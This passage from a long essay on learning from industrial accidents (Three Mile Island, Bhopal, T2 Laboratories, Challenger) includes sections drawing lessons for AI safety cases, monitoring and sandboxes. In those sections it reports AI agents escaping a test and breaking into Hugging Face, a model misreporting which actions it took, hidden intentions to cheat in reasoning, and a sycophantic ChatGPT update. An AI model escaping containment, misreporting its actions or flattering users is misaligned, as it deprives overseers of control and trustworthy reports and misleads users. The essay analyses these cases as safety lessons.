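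Better accident courses for engineers would have done little about this, because the engineers who wrote the warnings already understood the danger. The operators didn't. The Davis-Besse story would have been an easy case of near transfer for them, because it involved the same kind of valve, the same misleading water level and the same temptation to turn off the pumps. Three Mile Island therefore strongly supports teaching from accidents, provided someone is responsible for getting each case to the people who might need it next.

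The industry also had a general forecast in WASH-1400, a 1974 study of reactor risks. It found that small leaks were much more likely than the large pipe breaks on which the NRC concentrated, and could do as much damage. American plants had run for more than 400 reactor-years by 1979, and the Commission noted that, by the study's figures, an accident like this one was to be expected.

### What the industry built

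Within nine months of the accident, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends teams that include staff from other plants to inspect each site, grades what they find, and gives the grade to the company's chief executive in confidence. It also reviews fault reports from across the industry and circulates the important ones with recommendations. On the next visit, inspectors check whether the plant has acted on the recommendations. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because a meltdown at one company's plant could have ended the business for all of them.

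The NRC made part of this a legal duty. Every plant had to have a procedure for getting lessons from its own events and from events elsewhere to its operators and into their training.

Simulators also changed. The crew at Three Mile Island had practised on the manufacturer's simulator, which could not reproduce a rising pressurizer level together with falling pressure, so they could not have rehearsed the accident. By the early 1990s the NRC required plants to train operators on a simulator that matched their own control room. An operator can now read about a stuck valve at another plant and then practise dealing with one on a copy of her own panel. Few of the airline courses described earlier connect reading about an accident with practising the response so directly.

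### What the record can and cannot show

By the industry's own count, the average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. No American power reactor has had an accident comparable to Three Mile Island since, in more than 4,000 reactor-years. If the risk per reactor-year had been constant, the chance that the one accident would fall in the first 400 or so reactor-years would have been about one in eleven. So the plants have probably become safer, though a single accident is weak evidence.

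As with CRM, it is much harder to say what teaching contributed, because the plants made other changes in the same years. They installed indicators that showed the real position of the relief valve, rewrote their emergency procedures so that operators could respond to symptoms without first diagnosing the cause, and replaced unreliable equipment. Owners also had good financial reasons to avoid shutdowns, since an idle reactor earns nothing. A shutdown usually means the safety system is working as intended, so a low count could in principle mean that staff had become reluctant to stop the reactor. Plants got their own simulators in different years, so researchers could have compared plants that got them early with those that got them late, although the early buyers may simply have been better-run companies.

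There is evidence on both sides from Davis-Besse itself. In June 1985 the plant lost all its feedwater and the relief valve failed to close properly, as in 1977. This time an operator soon closed the block valve, the crew restored the feedwater, and the core was unharmed. The crew seems to have learned the lesson, although it also had better procedures than its predecessors.

In 2002, workers at the same plant found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the pressure. The industry had known for years that boric acid corrodes this steel, and the NRC had written to plants about it in 1988. Staff at Davis-Besse had seen rust-coloured deposits on the lid and had been replacing air filters clogged with rust. The NRC's review concluded that the plant, the industry and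 the NRC had all failed to follow up on relevant experience from elsewhere. Unlike in 1979, the plant had received the reports, but they had not led anyone to clean the lid and look at the steel underneath. Reviews by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency around that time also found that events kept recurring after plants had received reports about them.

### Can an organisation learn its way out of accidents?

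Charles Perrow, the sociologist who coined the term "system accident", wrote a paper on Three Mile Island for the President's Commission and developed it into his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that some systems, including nuclear plants, will have accidents sooner or later, however hard people try to prevent them, because they are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot directly see. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another quickly, leaving little time to stop and think. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so problems there can usually wait.

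Perrow thought that this requires managers to make two demands that are hard to combine. Tight coupling means that staff must promptly follow drilled procedures, but because the system is complex, they must also be able to improvise when the procedures don't fit. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power.

Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts disagreed with Perrow. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, and found that these organisations ran dangerous operations with remarkably few serious accidents. During busy flight operations on a carrier, authority shifts from the usual hierarchy to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Crews practise constantly, and commanders praise people who own up to mistakes. If they are right, an organisation can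 switch between obedience and improvisation, and the dilemma Perrow described is less severe than he thought.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He had expected the record to favour the optimists but found a long list of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, a radar station falsely reported a missile heading for Florida because operators had been running a training exercise with a test tape that simulated an attack.

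Three Mile Island is a weak example of Perrow's theory. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins points out that people had already seen the supposedly unforeseeable interaction at Davis-Besse and written memos about it. Three people independently picked out this warning in advance, and the remedy was a page of instructions. Perrow could answer that large organisations produce so many warnings that the important one stands out only afterwards, which may well be true in general but doesn't fit this case. The theory is also hard to refute, because its supporters can say after a long run without accidents that the next one hasn't happened yet. The optimists can likewise say after an accident that the organisation wasn't highly reliable after all. Leveson objects that both camps confuse reliability with safety, since a reactor that shuts down at every minor fluctuation is unreliable but safe.

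The dispute affects what a course should teach and to whom. If Perrow is right, stories of past accidents will not prepare operators for the next strange combination of faults, and the people who most need the course are the designers who can make a system simpler or slower and the executives who decide whether to build it. If the Berkeley group is right, operators need constant rehearsal, and managers need to learn to welcome bad news. A company could act on both views, but a course that covers only the Berkeley group's may leave people thinking that good teamwork can manage anything.

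The phrase "safety culture" also comes from the nuclear industry. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced it after the 1986 Chernobyl explosion to describe the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats danger.

### Safety cases for AI

A nuclear operator has the burden of satisfying a regulator that a plant is safe before starting it up. In Britain it does this with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

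AI researchers began to adapt safety cases in 2024. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer might argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers be able to explain why their most capable systems are safe enough to develop and to deploy.

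Suppose a company argues that its new model can't break into a power grid. Its evidence is that the model failed a set of hacking tests. The argument holds only if the tests were hard enough, the model performed as well as it could, and nobody later gives it better tools. In a safety case, the company must write these assumptions down so that critics can attack them one by one.

In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines that propose structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.) The company calls full safety cases a "north star", and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings unexpected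 complexity.

The procedure has some good safeguards on paper. According to 卜's report for a Chinese financial news site, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague has to look for flaws in the safety argument and write a dissent, and the team has to reply. The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review it, and each can veto the run. The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Perrow would probably approve of that rule most, because it loosens the coupling by giving people time to think.

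OpenAI's rule on written dissent would have suited Babcock & Wilcox in 1978, where the engineer had no right to an answer and his memo could therefore wait in another department for months. Under the rule, a team would have to respond to the criticism before going ahead, although the rule can't ensure a good response.

The guidelines cover only the reinforcement learning stage, not deployment inside or outside the company (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). The people with the veto all work for OpenAI, whereas at a nuclear plant the NRC decides. The US Congress had not passed a federal framework for AI when OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules in September 2026 (The Business Times, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose filling part of the gap with independent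 auditors who can see confidential records and interview staff. They grade such audits on four levels of assurance and think that the top two are not yet feasible.

### Defence in depth, and what the light shows

Nuclear plants also rely on defence in depth, layers of protection like the slices in Reason's Swiss cheese model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's own version. During model training, when engineers know least about how a model will behave, OpenAI depends mainly on monitoring and on sandboxes, environments that limit what the model can reach. Once people use the model for real work, its alignment (whether it does what its developers intend) and the controls around it matter more. OpenAI adopted much of this after its agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

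At Three Mile Island, the emergency pumps were the relevant layer of protection, and they worked until the operators turned them down. Another layer would not have helped much if the operators had misread that one too. Students in an AI course could learn more from the indicator light than from the general advice to have many layers.

The light showed only that a command had been sent to the valve, but the crew took it to show the valve's actual position. Engineers who supervise AI agents can easily make the same mistake, because an agent may report that it has deleted a file or stayed within its permissions when it has not. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because the model was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A model's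 written reasoning has a similar weakness, and OpenAI notes that a model that states its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. Engineers should therefore check the file system or the network log, just as the operators needed an instrument that measured the valve itself.

### Objections to the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them are about bombs, treaties and rivalry between states, which have little to do with running a plant. In a newer group of works, researchers examine domestic safety regulation and are fairly optimistic about borrowing from it. Some of them want "affirmative safety", under which a developer must demonstrate that certain risks stay below limits set in advance.

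Hatz collects serious objections to comparing AI with nuclear technology. AI is software, which spreads more easily than uranium, and it changes faster than regulators can respond. Private companies lead its development, and people don't agree on how dangerous it is. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even where the two fields differ, because it supplies concepts, warnings about what failed, and precedents for bold proposals. This defence works well for teaching, which aims to give people better questions, but less well for a safety case, which has to be right about the particular system.

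In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) explains that a safety engineer begins by defining the system's boundary and the conditions in which it will operate. For a reactor, both are fairly clear. A general-purpose AI agent can write programs, use other people's websites and take on tasks its designers never considered, so it is hard to say where the system ends or which conditions to assume. Long thinks that engineers who try will face unsolved scientific questions about how intelligent agents work.

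Westover (2026) goes further in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, arguing that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. He expects that auditors under commercial pressure would therefore approve dangerous models on loose judgement, falsely reassuring the public. He also points out that thieves could steal a dangerous model even if its developer never deployed it. He instead wants legal limits on using AI in AI research while a real science of risk assessment develops.

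The history of WASH-1400 partly supports this argument but also complicates it. Nuclear engineers had a method for estimating risk, and it identified the right kind of accident five years before it happened, but the NRC did not use the method systematically. AI developers have much less to go on, since they lack decades of failure rates for the parts of a model. Better science would help, but someone with authority must also be willing to act on the results. Westover is probably right that today's safety cases can't be the only basis for the decision. They may still be worth writing, because a dissenting engineer can argue with a written assumption much more easily than with a general feeling that things are fine.

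Thezvi welcomes OpenAI's list but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count any attempt by a model to do something forbidden as an incident, even if a safeguard blocks it. The Davis-Besse event of 1977 is a good argument for this rule. It was easy to put aside because it did no serious harm, but it could have taught operators almost everything they needed to know.

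AI developers have not yet built anything like INPO, though Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027. That body may lack some of INPO's advantages. In 1979 most American utilities had a local monopoly, so a company lost nothing by telling the others about a faulty valve. The NRC also backed INPO and could shut down a plant whose owner ignored its peers. AI companies compete for the same customers, and a detailed account of how an agent escaped its sandbox may show rivals how a company builds its models.

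## Bhopal, T2 Laboratories and safety in the chemical engineering degree

Most of the safeguards at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal were already out of service when gas escaped on the night of 2 December 1984. Chemical companies and their regulators changed a great deal afterwards, but for another 27 years an American university could award an accredited chemical engineering degree without teaching the hazards of chemical processes. The accreditation requirements changed after a much smaller accident at T2 Laboratories, a Florida company with twelve employees.

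### The safeguards at Bhopal

The plant made its pesticide from methyl isocyanate (MIC), a toxic liquid that boils at 39°C and reacts violently with water. Tank 610 held about 41 tonnes of MIC. Roughly a tonne of water got into the tank that night, the mixture heated up, and the rising pressure opened the relief valve. Gas escaped over the sleeping city for about two hours.

Refrigeration should have kept the tank near 0°C, which would have slowed the reaction and given the crew more time. The plant had shut it off in June, according to *The Crime of Union Carbide 07*, a page on a campaign website. *The Crime of Union Carbide 03* quotes Union Carbide's own investigators, who put the temperature before the accident at 15 to 20°C. Staff had disconnected the tank's high-temperature alarm along with the refrigeration, so it could not warn the crew. IChemE's *Lessons Learned Database* lists this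 among the critical factors.

Escaping gas should have gone through a scrubber, a tower that neutralises MIC with caustic soda, but the scrubber had been on standby since October. The caustic was warm the next morning, so the scrubber may have destroyed some of the gas, according to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012). A flare should have burned whatever got past the scrubber, but it had been out of service for about three months, according to *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984*, a summary by HSE, the British safety regulator. The last defence was a water spray, which could only reach vapour near the ground.

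The operators hesitated to sound the siren, and the hospitals didn't know which gas they were dealing with. About 2,000 people died within a short time. The Indian government later put the death toll at 15,248 (*Remembering Bhopal 40 years on*, Loss Prevention Bulletin, 2024).

Investigators never agreed on how water got into the tank at Bhopal. Union Carbide blamed sabotage by one person, while Indian government scientists blamed corporate negligence. Both sides accepted that the refrigeration, alarms, scrubber and flare were not working, and that nobody had fitted slip blinds, the metal plates that block a pipe while workers wash it out.

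### A series of reasonable changes

Bhopal is easy to teach as a list of broken safeguards. *Bhopal gas tragedy* (Kok, Choong and colleagues, 2019), a case study from a Malaysian university, presents it this way. Students also need to know why anyone at the plant was using water near methyl isocyanate. *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (Bloch and Vaughen, 2024) traces this to several decisions that each solved a real problem.

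Union Carbide's design standard called for stainless steel pipes, because rust makes MIC turn into a solid that clogs them. To save money, the Bhopal engineers used ordinary carbon steel for the vent pipes. They expected a constant flow of nitrogen to keep out moist air and prevent rust.

Later, the pumps that moved MIC out of the tank proved unreliable, so the plant pushed the liquid out with nitrogen instead, raising the tank pressure from 2 to 14 pounds per square inch. To reach that pressure, operators had to close the vent valve, which cut off the flow that had protected the vent pipes. The pipes rusted and the solid built up, so workers began washing it out with water.

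By the end of November 1984 the tank could no longer hold pressure, probably because the solid had kept its vent valve from closing. Bloch and Vaughen think an attempt to flush this valve let the water in. This is a reconstruction, and Union Carbide's sabotage theory contradicts it, but the solid, the rust and the routine washing are well documented.

The American rules that followed Bhopal address this kind of drift. Since 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has required plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals to have a written procedure for "management of change". Before changing its equipment, chemicals or procedures, a plant must consider what the change could do to safety and train the affected staff. Swapping a part for an identical one is exempt. HSE treats even the shutdown of Bhopal's refrigeration as a plant modification that called for a hazard and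 operability study (HAZOP), in which a team works through a process and asks what would happen if, for example, a flow stopped or a temperature rose too high.

A review of the new way of moving MIC might still have missed the danger. The reviewer would have had to know that the engineers had decided years earlier to use the nitrogen to protect the pipes as well.

### What the engineers at T2 did not know

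T2 Laboratories made a gasoline additive in Jacksonville. Its owners, a chemist and a chemical engineer, both had bachelor's degrees and industry experience, but neither had worked with reactive chemicals before. The account below comes from *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents much as the NTSB investigates air crashes.

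The chemist tested the recipe about 110 times in a one-litre glass reactor and never saw it overheat, but none of his tests went above 380°F. When the Board had the recipe tested, a second and far more violent reaction between the sodium in the mixture and the solvent began above 390°F.

The small reactor was also misleading because it lost heat more easily. A reaction produces heat throughout its volume but loses it through the surface, and as a reactor gets larger, its volume grows faster than its surface area. T2's production reactor held 2,450 gallons, more than 9,000 times as much as the glass one. If the two had the same shape, the large reactor had about a twentieth as much surface per gallon. The glass reactor sometimes needed heating to keep the reaction going, while the large one needed strong cooling to keep it under control.

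In the large reactor, three of the first ten batches heated up unexpectedly, and the fifth ran out of control. T2 changed the recipe after each batch, so it could not isolate the cause. After batch 11, the engineer told investors that the plant had started up successfully. From batch 42, the company increased the batch size by a third, with no record of further analysis.

A consultant had told T2 to carry out a HAZOP, but the Board found no evidence that it did. The reactor's only cooling was city water, with no backup ready for use. Its rupture disk, a plate designed to burst and release excess pressure, was set at 400 pounds per square inch. The Board calculated that a disk set at 75 would probably have vented the first reaction in time to prevent the second.

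The cooling failed during batch 175 on 19 December 2007. The operator had a colleague call the owners, and the engineer went to the control room to help. Ten minutes after the call, the reactor exploded with the force of 1,400 pounds of TNT. The blast killed the engineer and three employees and injured 32 people, 28 of them at neighbouring businesses.

### Was a better degree the right remedy?

The Board concluded that the root cause was T2's failure to recognise the danger of a runaway reaction, and then asked why. A 2006 survey of 180 American chemical engineering departments had found that only 11% required a course in process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases in chemical plants) and another 13% offered one as an option. The engineer had been active on a board that advised his old university on its curriculum. T2 had also employed three other chemical engineers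 to run the reactor, so the lack of knowledge was probably not just one man's oversight.

According to JPT, an oil industry magazine, the British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz argued that there is no such thing as a root cause, only a point at which people stop asking questions. The Board traced the T2 explosion to the owners' ignorance and then to their degrees, but it could equally have traced it to the law. OSHA's process safety rules did not cover the step that exploded, because the mixture did not meet the legal definition of a flammable liquid. In 2002 the Board had counted 167 serious accidents with reactive chemicals over about two decades, more than half of them involving chemicals outside the federal rules, and had asked for wider coverage. By 2009 the regulators had not fully acted on that request. All three of the Board's recommendations after T2 concerned education, which may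 have been easier to change.

A course would have taught the engineer to ask what happens above the normal operating temperature and to treat batch five as a reason to stop, but it would not have given a company short of money a reason to pay for the HAZOP its consultant had already recommended.

### Seven words in the accreditation rules

ABET accredits American engineering degrees and takes advice on chemical engineering from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE). The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) asked both to make awareness of reactive hazards a requirement of the chemical engineering degree. In April 2011 the CSB rated ABET's response acceptable but kept the recommendation open (Warner, *Board Action Report*, 2011). That October ABET approved a broader change than the CSB had requested, covering all chemical process hazards (CSB, *CSB Applauds AIChE's Response to Including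 Reactive Hazard Awareness*, 2012).

Less than four years passed between the explosion and the new rule, which is quick for a change to a national curriculum. The rule requires students to learn to design, analyse and control processes, "including the hazards associated with these processes". ABET's *Proposed Program Criteria*, a revision under discussion in late 2025, keeps the phrase. The rule doesn't specify a number of hours or a particular accident, so one department can teach a full course and another a few lectures.

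Teachers had plenty of material. The Board released a free video about the explosion. AIChE's safety education committee had been producing teaching modules since 1992, and in 2008 it began awarding students online certificates, some for modules on runaway reactions. *The Integration of Process Safety Into a Chemical Reaction Engineering Course* (2010) made T2 an example for the class where students learn to calculate reaction rates. The example seems to fit well there, because students can see how the danger follows from equations they already have to learn.

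Other teachers ask students to make the decisions themselves. In a 2024 talk at Purdue University, *It Happened 40 Years Ago*, Bloch and Vaughen asked the audience what they would do about the problems at Bhopal. Decision games also add time pressure and consequences. In *Contents Under Pressure*, a student runs a simulated chemical plant and has to weigh safety against production.

The numbers that accompanied these reforms are weak evidence of whether graduates spot more hazards. AIChE issued about 800 certificates in the first year, but that count measures participation and at most some knowledge. The Board judged its recommendation by whether the accreditation rule changed. Researchers could test hazard recognition directly by asking two groups of students, only one of which had studied T2, to scale up an unfamiliar recipe. The instructions would not mention safety. The researchers could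 then count how many students in each group asked for tests above the operating temperature, and repeat the exercise a year later.

### What works for workers

Researchers have studied safety training far more in workplaces than in degree courses. In 2006 Michael Burke and colleagues pooled 95 studies and sorted the training by how actively people took part, from lectures, videos and pamphlets at the low end to hands-on practice with feedback at the high end. The most engaging methods were about three times as effective as the least engaging at building knowledge and skills, according to Mariani, Petruzziello and colleagues (2022), in *Development and Initial Validation of the Safety Training Engagement Scale (STE-S)*. They also did more to reduce accidents and illness, though the results for behaviour on the job were mixed. By this classification, showing the T2 video without any discussion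 is one of the weakest ways to teach the case.

Robson and colleagues partly disagreed in another review. They found strong evidence that training changes behaviour but inconsistent effects on health, though the health findings came from only three studies, two of which tested very brief courses. Burke and colleagues qualified their own result in a 2011 meta-analysis, *The Dread Factor*. They found that engaging methods had a large advantage over lectures where the hazard was severe, but that lectures did about as well where it was mild. This is encouraging for teaching about explosions, but such comparisons are mostly between trainees in different studies, and employers who pay for hands-on practice may also take safety more seriously in other ways.

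Mariani and colleagues developed a five-question scale to check whether trainees find courses that are meant to be engaging so in practice. They tested it on more than a thousand people taking safety courses in the chemical industry. Trainees report how involved and absorbed they felt, so the scale measures only their reactions to the course.

In *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022) reviewed 100 studies, 16 of them randomised trials. They found that engineering controls such as machine guards prevented more injuries than other approaches, including training, and worked best when workers did not have to decide whether to use them. They concluded that training does not work without other efforts, although they rated the evidence on training as limited and their search ended in 2015.

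There are two reasons not to apply this finding directly to the engineering degree. Much of the weak training aimed to reduce injuries in general, whereas the T2 case covers one hazard in detail. The review also covered people exposed to machines and chemicals, while a chemical engineering degree trains the people who design the controls. T2's engineer chose the size of the rupture disk, so for someone in his position, a good course could have led to an engineering control.

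Training can also be an indirect way to blame workers. Ricci and Bracco (2022), in *Introduction to The Special Issue “Safety Training Effectiveness”*, describe managers who respond to an accident with a course on following procedures and think they have avoided blaming anyone. The course still treats the workers as the problem, and it can make them distrust better training later. At Bhopal, training the night shift would not have restored the refrigeration, which had been switched off.

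### Why organisations forget

Kletz spent much of his career as a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI. In *Lessons from Disaster* (1993) he argued that organisations have no memory. People learn from an accident, but they retire or change jobs and take the knowledge with them, and some years later the company has the same accident again.

He recommended that every instruction and design standard include a note of the reason for it and an account of the accident that led to it. Each control room should keep a folder of old accident reports for newcomers to read. Safety bulletins should cover old accidents as well as recent ones, and universities should teach them. Nobody should remove equipment or abandon a procedure before finding out why it was introduced.

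A note explaining that nitrogen kept the vent pipes from rusting could have made someone at Bhopal hesitate before closing the valve. T2 lost knowledge within a few years, even though its owners never left. An early version of its operating procedures explained what to do if the cooling failed, but the version in use on the day of the explosion did not.

Kletz based his claim on long experience and a large collection of cases, but it explains some disasters better than others. At Bhopal, there were people who remembered earlier problems but had little power to change anything. A worker died after a leak at the plant, and a few months later a 1982 Union Carbide audit warned of a possible toxic release. When other workers protested about safety, the company dismissed three union leaders.

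A retired HSE inspector, writing in the Loss Prevention Bulletin, thinks the memory of Bhopal is now fading. In *Keeping Bhopal Relevant for the Next Generation of Engineers*, Petruzzelli wants students to keep hearing about it so that they develop a "sense of vulnerability".

### What you don't have can't leak

Kletz is better known for inherently safer design, which means removing a hazard instead of adding equipment to contain it. He summed it up in the phrase "What you don't have, can't leak". Engineers can eliminate a dangerous substance, replace it with a safer one, keep less of it, use it under milder conditions, or simplify the plant so that fewer things can go wrong. They can also build the plant far from where people live.

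MIC was only an intermediate, a chemical the plant made to turn into something else. Union Carbide's older route to the same pesticide had used a different intermediate. The plant could convert at most three tonnes of MIC a day, yet tanks 610 and 611 together held about 84 tonnes, enough for four weeks. Large German and Japanese companies would not store MIC in big tanks, according to *The export of hazardous industries in 2015*. The National Research Council describes how DuPont began making MIC at a plant in Texas in 1985 without storing it.

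Inherently safer design has an advantage over scrubbers and flares, which protect people only if someone keeps them running. If a plant has no large tank of MIC, its safety depends less on whether the night shift remembers its training. AIChE's accreditation guidance (2020) suggests inherently safer design as one way for students to consider risk in their design projects.

### How far AI developers have taken this up

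AI researchers have adopted parts of inherently safer design, often under other names. Kush Varshney's *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) borrows the term itself, and one of its examples is using models simple enough for people to understand. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues came closer to Kletz's idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing text about dangerous biology from models' training data. Substantial further training on such text still did not teach the models the material, though they could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Giving an AI agent only the permissions it needs for a task, an old rule in computer security, is similar to keeping less of a dangerous chemical on site.

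But companies sell AI models for their general abilities, and the ability to find a flaw in software helps both defenders and attackers. DuPont could still sell its pesticide without a tank of MIC, whereas an AI developer that removes a capability may have no product left to sell. Many protections at AI companies, such as monitoring and sandboxes, are therefore more like Bhopal's scrubber and flare than DuPont's decision to do without the tank, and someone has to keep them working.

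Progress on reviewing changes has also been partial. OpenAI's voluntary guidelines on model training are one form of such review. California's law requires disclosure, in a report that developers must publish when they release a substantially modified frontier model, whereas OSHA's rule requires a review before the change.

OpenAI had an accident of this kind in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT so eager to please that it endorsed users' doubts and encouraged their anger. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together. Some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company released it because the other tests looked good, then withdrew it within days. As at Bhopal, reviewers who considered each change on its own could easily have approved them all.

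AI developers could object that a chemical plant changes its equipment occasionally, while they change their models and code all the time. University chemists have a similar problem. After an explosion in a laboratory at Texas Tech University, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked the American Chemical Society for guidance on hazards in research. The resulting guide gives examples of changes that might call for a new hazard analysis and discusses why researchers fail to notice important changes. An AI laboratory could write a similar list, which might include giving an agent internet access, connecting it to a new tool, or letting it run overnight without supervision.

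## Challenger, Columbia and the teaching of engineering ethics

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the shuttle's booster rockets, had warned NASA about the danger by phone the evening before, but their managers then withdrew the warning. These engineers had recognized the danger, whereas the owners of T2 Laboratories had not understood their reactor. Engineering schools have taught the phone call in ethics courses ever since, usually as a story about honest engineers overruled by their managers. The sociologist Diane Vaughan drew a different lesson from the same records, one that calls for a different kind of course.

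### The evening before the launch

Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings in every joint kept the burning gas inside. At ignition the pressure bent the joint slightly open, and the first ring had to spring into the widening gap within a fraction of a second. Cold rubber is stiff and slow to do this. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by William Rogers, that sealing the gap with a cold ring was like shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

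If the first ring failed within the first 170 milliseconds, the second ring would probably seal the joint as a backup. After that, the joint might have opened so far that the second ring no longer touched the metal. Boisjoly feared that a cold first ring would move too slowly and fail when the backup could no longer seal the joint.

Forecasters expected 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. On the coldest previous launch, in January 1985, Thiokol estimated that the O-rings were at 53°F. Hot gas got past the first O-ring on that flight and turned the grease behind it jet black, along an arc of 80 degrees on one booster and 110 degrees on the other. At 8:45 p.m., 34 people at three sites joined a conference call. Thiokol's engineers went through the charts they had faxed, some of them handwritten, and Bob Lund, the vice president for engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F.

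Someone on the call objected that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the leak on the cold flight was much worse. But he couldn't quantify the effect of temperature because he still didn't have the test data he had been trying to get since October.

Both sides considered only the flights with damaged rings, and among those flights temperature seems to make little difference. When the Rogers Commission included the flights without damage, it found damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer and on all four flights at 63°F or colder. If temperature had no effect, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about one in 300.

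Edward Tufte, a statistician known for his books on charts, argued in 1997 that the engineers' argument would have been convincing if they had plotted all the flights by temperature. Boisjoly and three co-authors replied that Tufte had misunderstood their argument and confused air temperature with ring temperature. Even a perfect chart would have had no data between 26°F and 53°F, so the engineers would still have had to guess how much worse the rings would perform.

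NASA's reaction was hostile. George Hardy, deputy head of science and engineering at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation, though he would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project there, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager, later said they had discussed a reassuring test in which rings with large pieces cut out had still sealed. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint for the managers again, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when nobody seemed to be listening. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers. When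 Thiokol came back on the line and recommended a launch, a Marshall official asked whether anyone had anything to add, and nobody spoke.

Lund's explanation to the Rogers Commission may be the most useful part of the record for a teacher. He said that Thiokol had always had to prove to NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening its staff were trying to prove that the rings would fail, and they backed down because they couldn't. He realised only days later that the roles had switched. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that they could never have proved it. Five of the six joints held the next morning, so a proof that every joint would fail would have been wrong.

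The managers with the final say over the launch knew none of this. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, told the Commission that he had decided not to report the matter to his own superiors. They also didn't know that Mulloy had waived a formal launch restriction on the joint for six flights in a row.

### Two lessons from one phone call

The Online Ethics Center, a website with teaching material on ethics in engineering and science, teaches the Challenger case through the people involved. Students read the memo in which Boisjoly warned, six months before the launch, that Thiokol could lose a flight and the launch pad with it. They learn that Mason, by Boisjoly's account, pressed for the launch. They also read about Bob Ebeling, an engineer who shared Boisjoly's worry but didn't confront the managers that night. Ten years later, Ebeling said he should have done more. The lesson for a young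 engineer is to speak up and to persist after the first refusal, much as flight crews now learn to do.

This story is accurate, but it makes the two sides look more distinct than they were. Hardy, who was appalled, worked on the engineering side of Marshall, and Lund had drawn up the advice not to launch before he gave in. Boisjoly told the Commission that he would never take away management's right to hear the engineers and then decide.

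Vaughan's book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) places the important decisions several years before the launch. She calls what happened the normalization of deviance, which the NASA history volume *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* explains as people gradually redefining an anomaly until it counted as normal.

The design of the shuttle's booster joint allowed no damage to the O-rings. When damage first appeared, engineers analysed it, concluded that the joint could tolerate it, and flew again. They no longer treated the next damaged ring as a warning, because they had predicted it. When a flight with worse damage returned safely, they counted it as experience that justified the next flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compares this experience to an elastic waistband, because it stretched to fit ever larger departures from the design.

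Vaughan adds structural secrecy, her term for how information gets lost between the layers of an organisation even if nobody is hiding it. On her account, the launch could go ahead without anyone on the call being a coward or breaking a rule. NASA normally demanded numbers in its reviews, and Thiokol's engineers accepted that standard but had none to offer.

The Rogers Commission judged NASA more harshly than Vaughan did. It found that NASA's own engineers had judged the design unacceptable, and that NASA then played down the growing damage in briefings and reports. If so, some people never saw the damage as normal, and Boisjoly's memo is further evidence of this. Vaughan could reply that warnings always look clearer in hindsight. The record probably best supports Vaughan on why the flights continued for years, and the Commission on why the final warning went no further than Reinartz.

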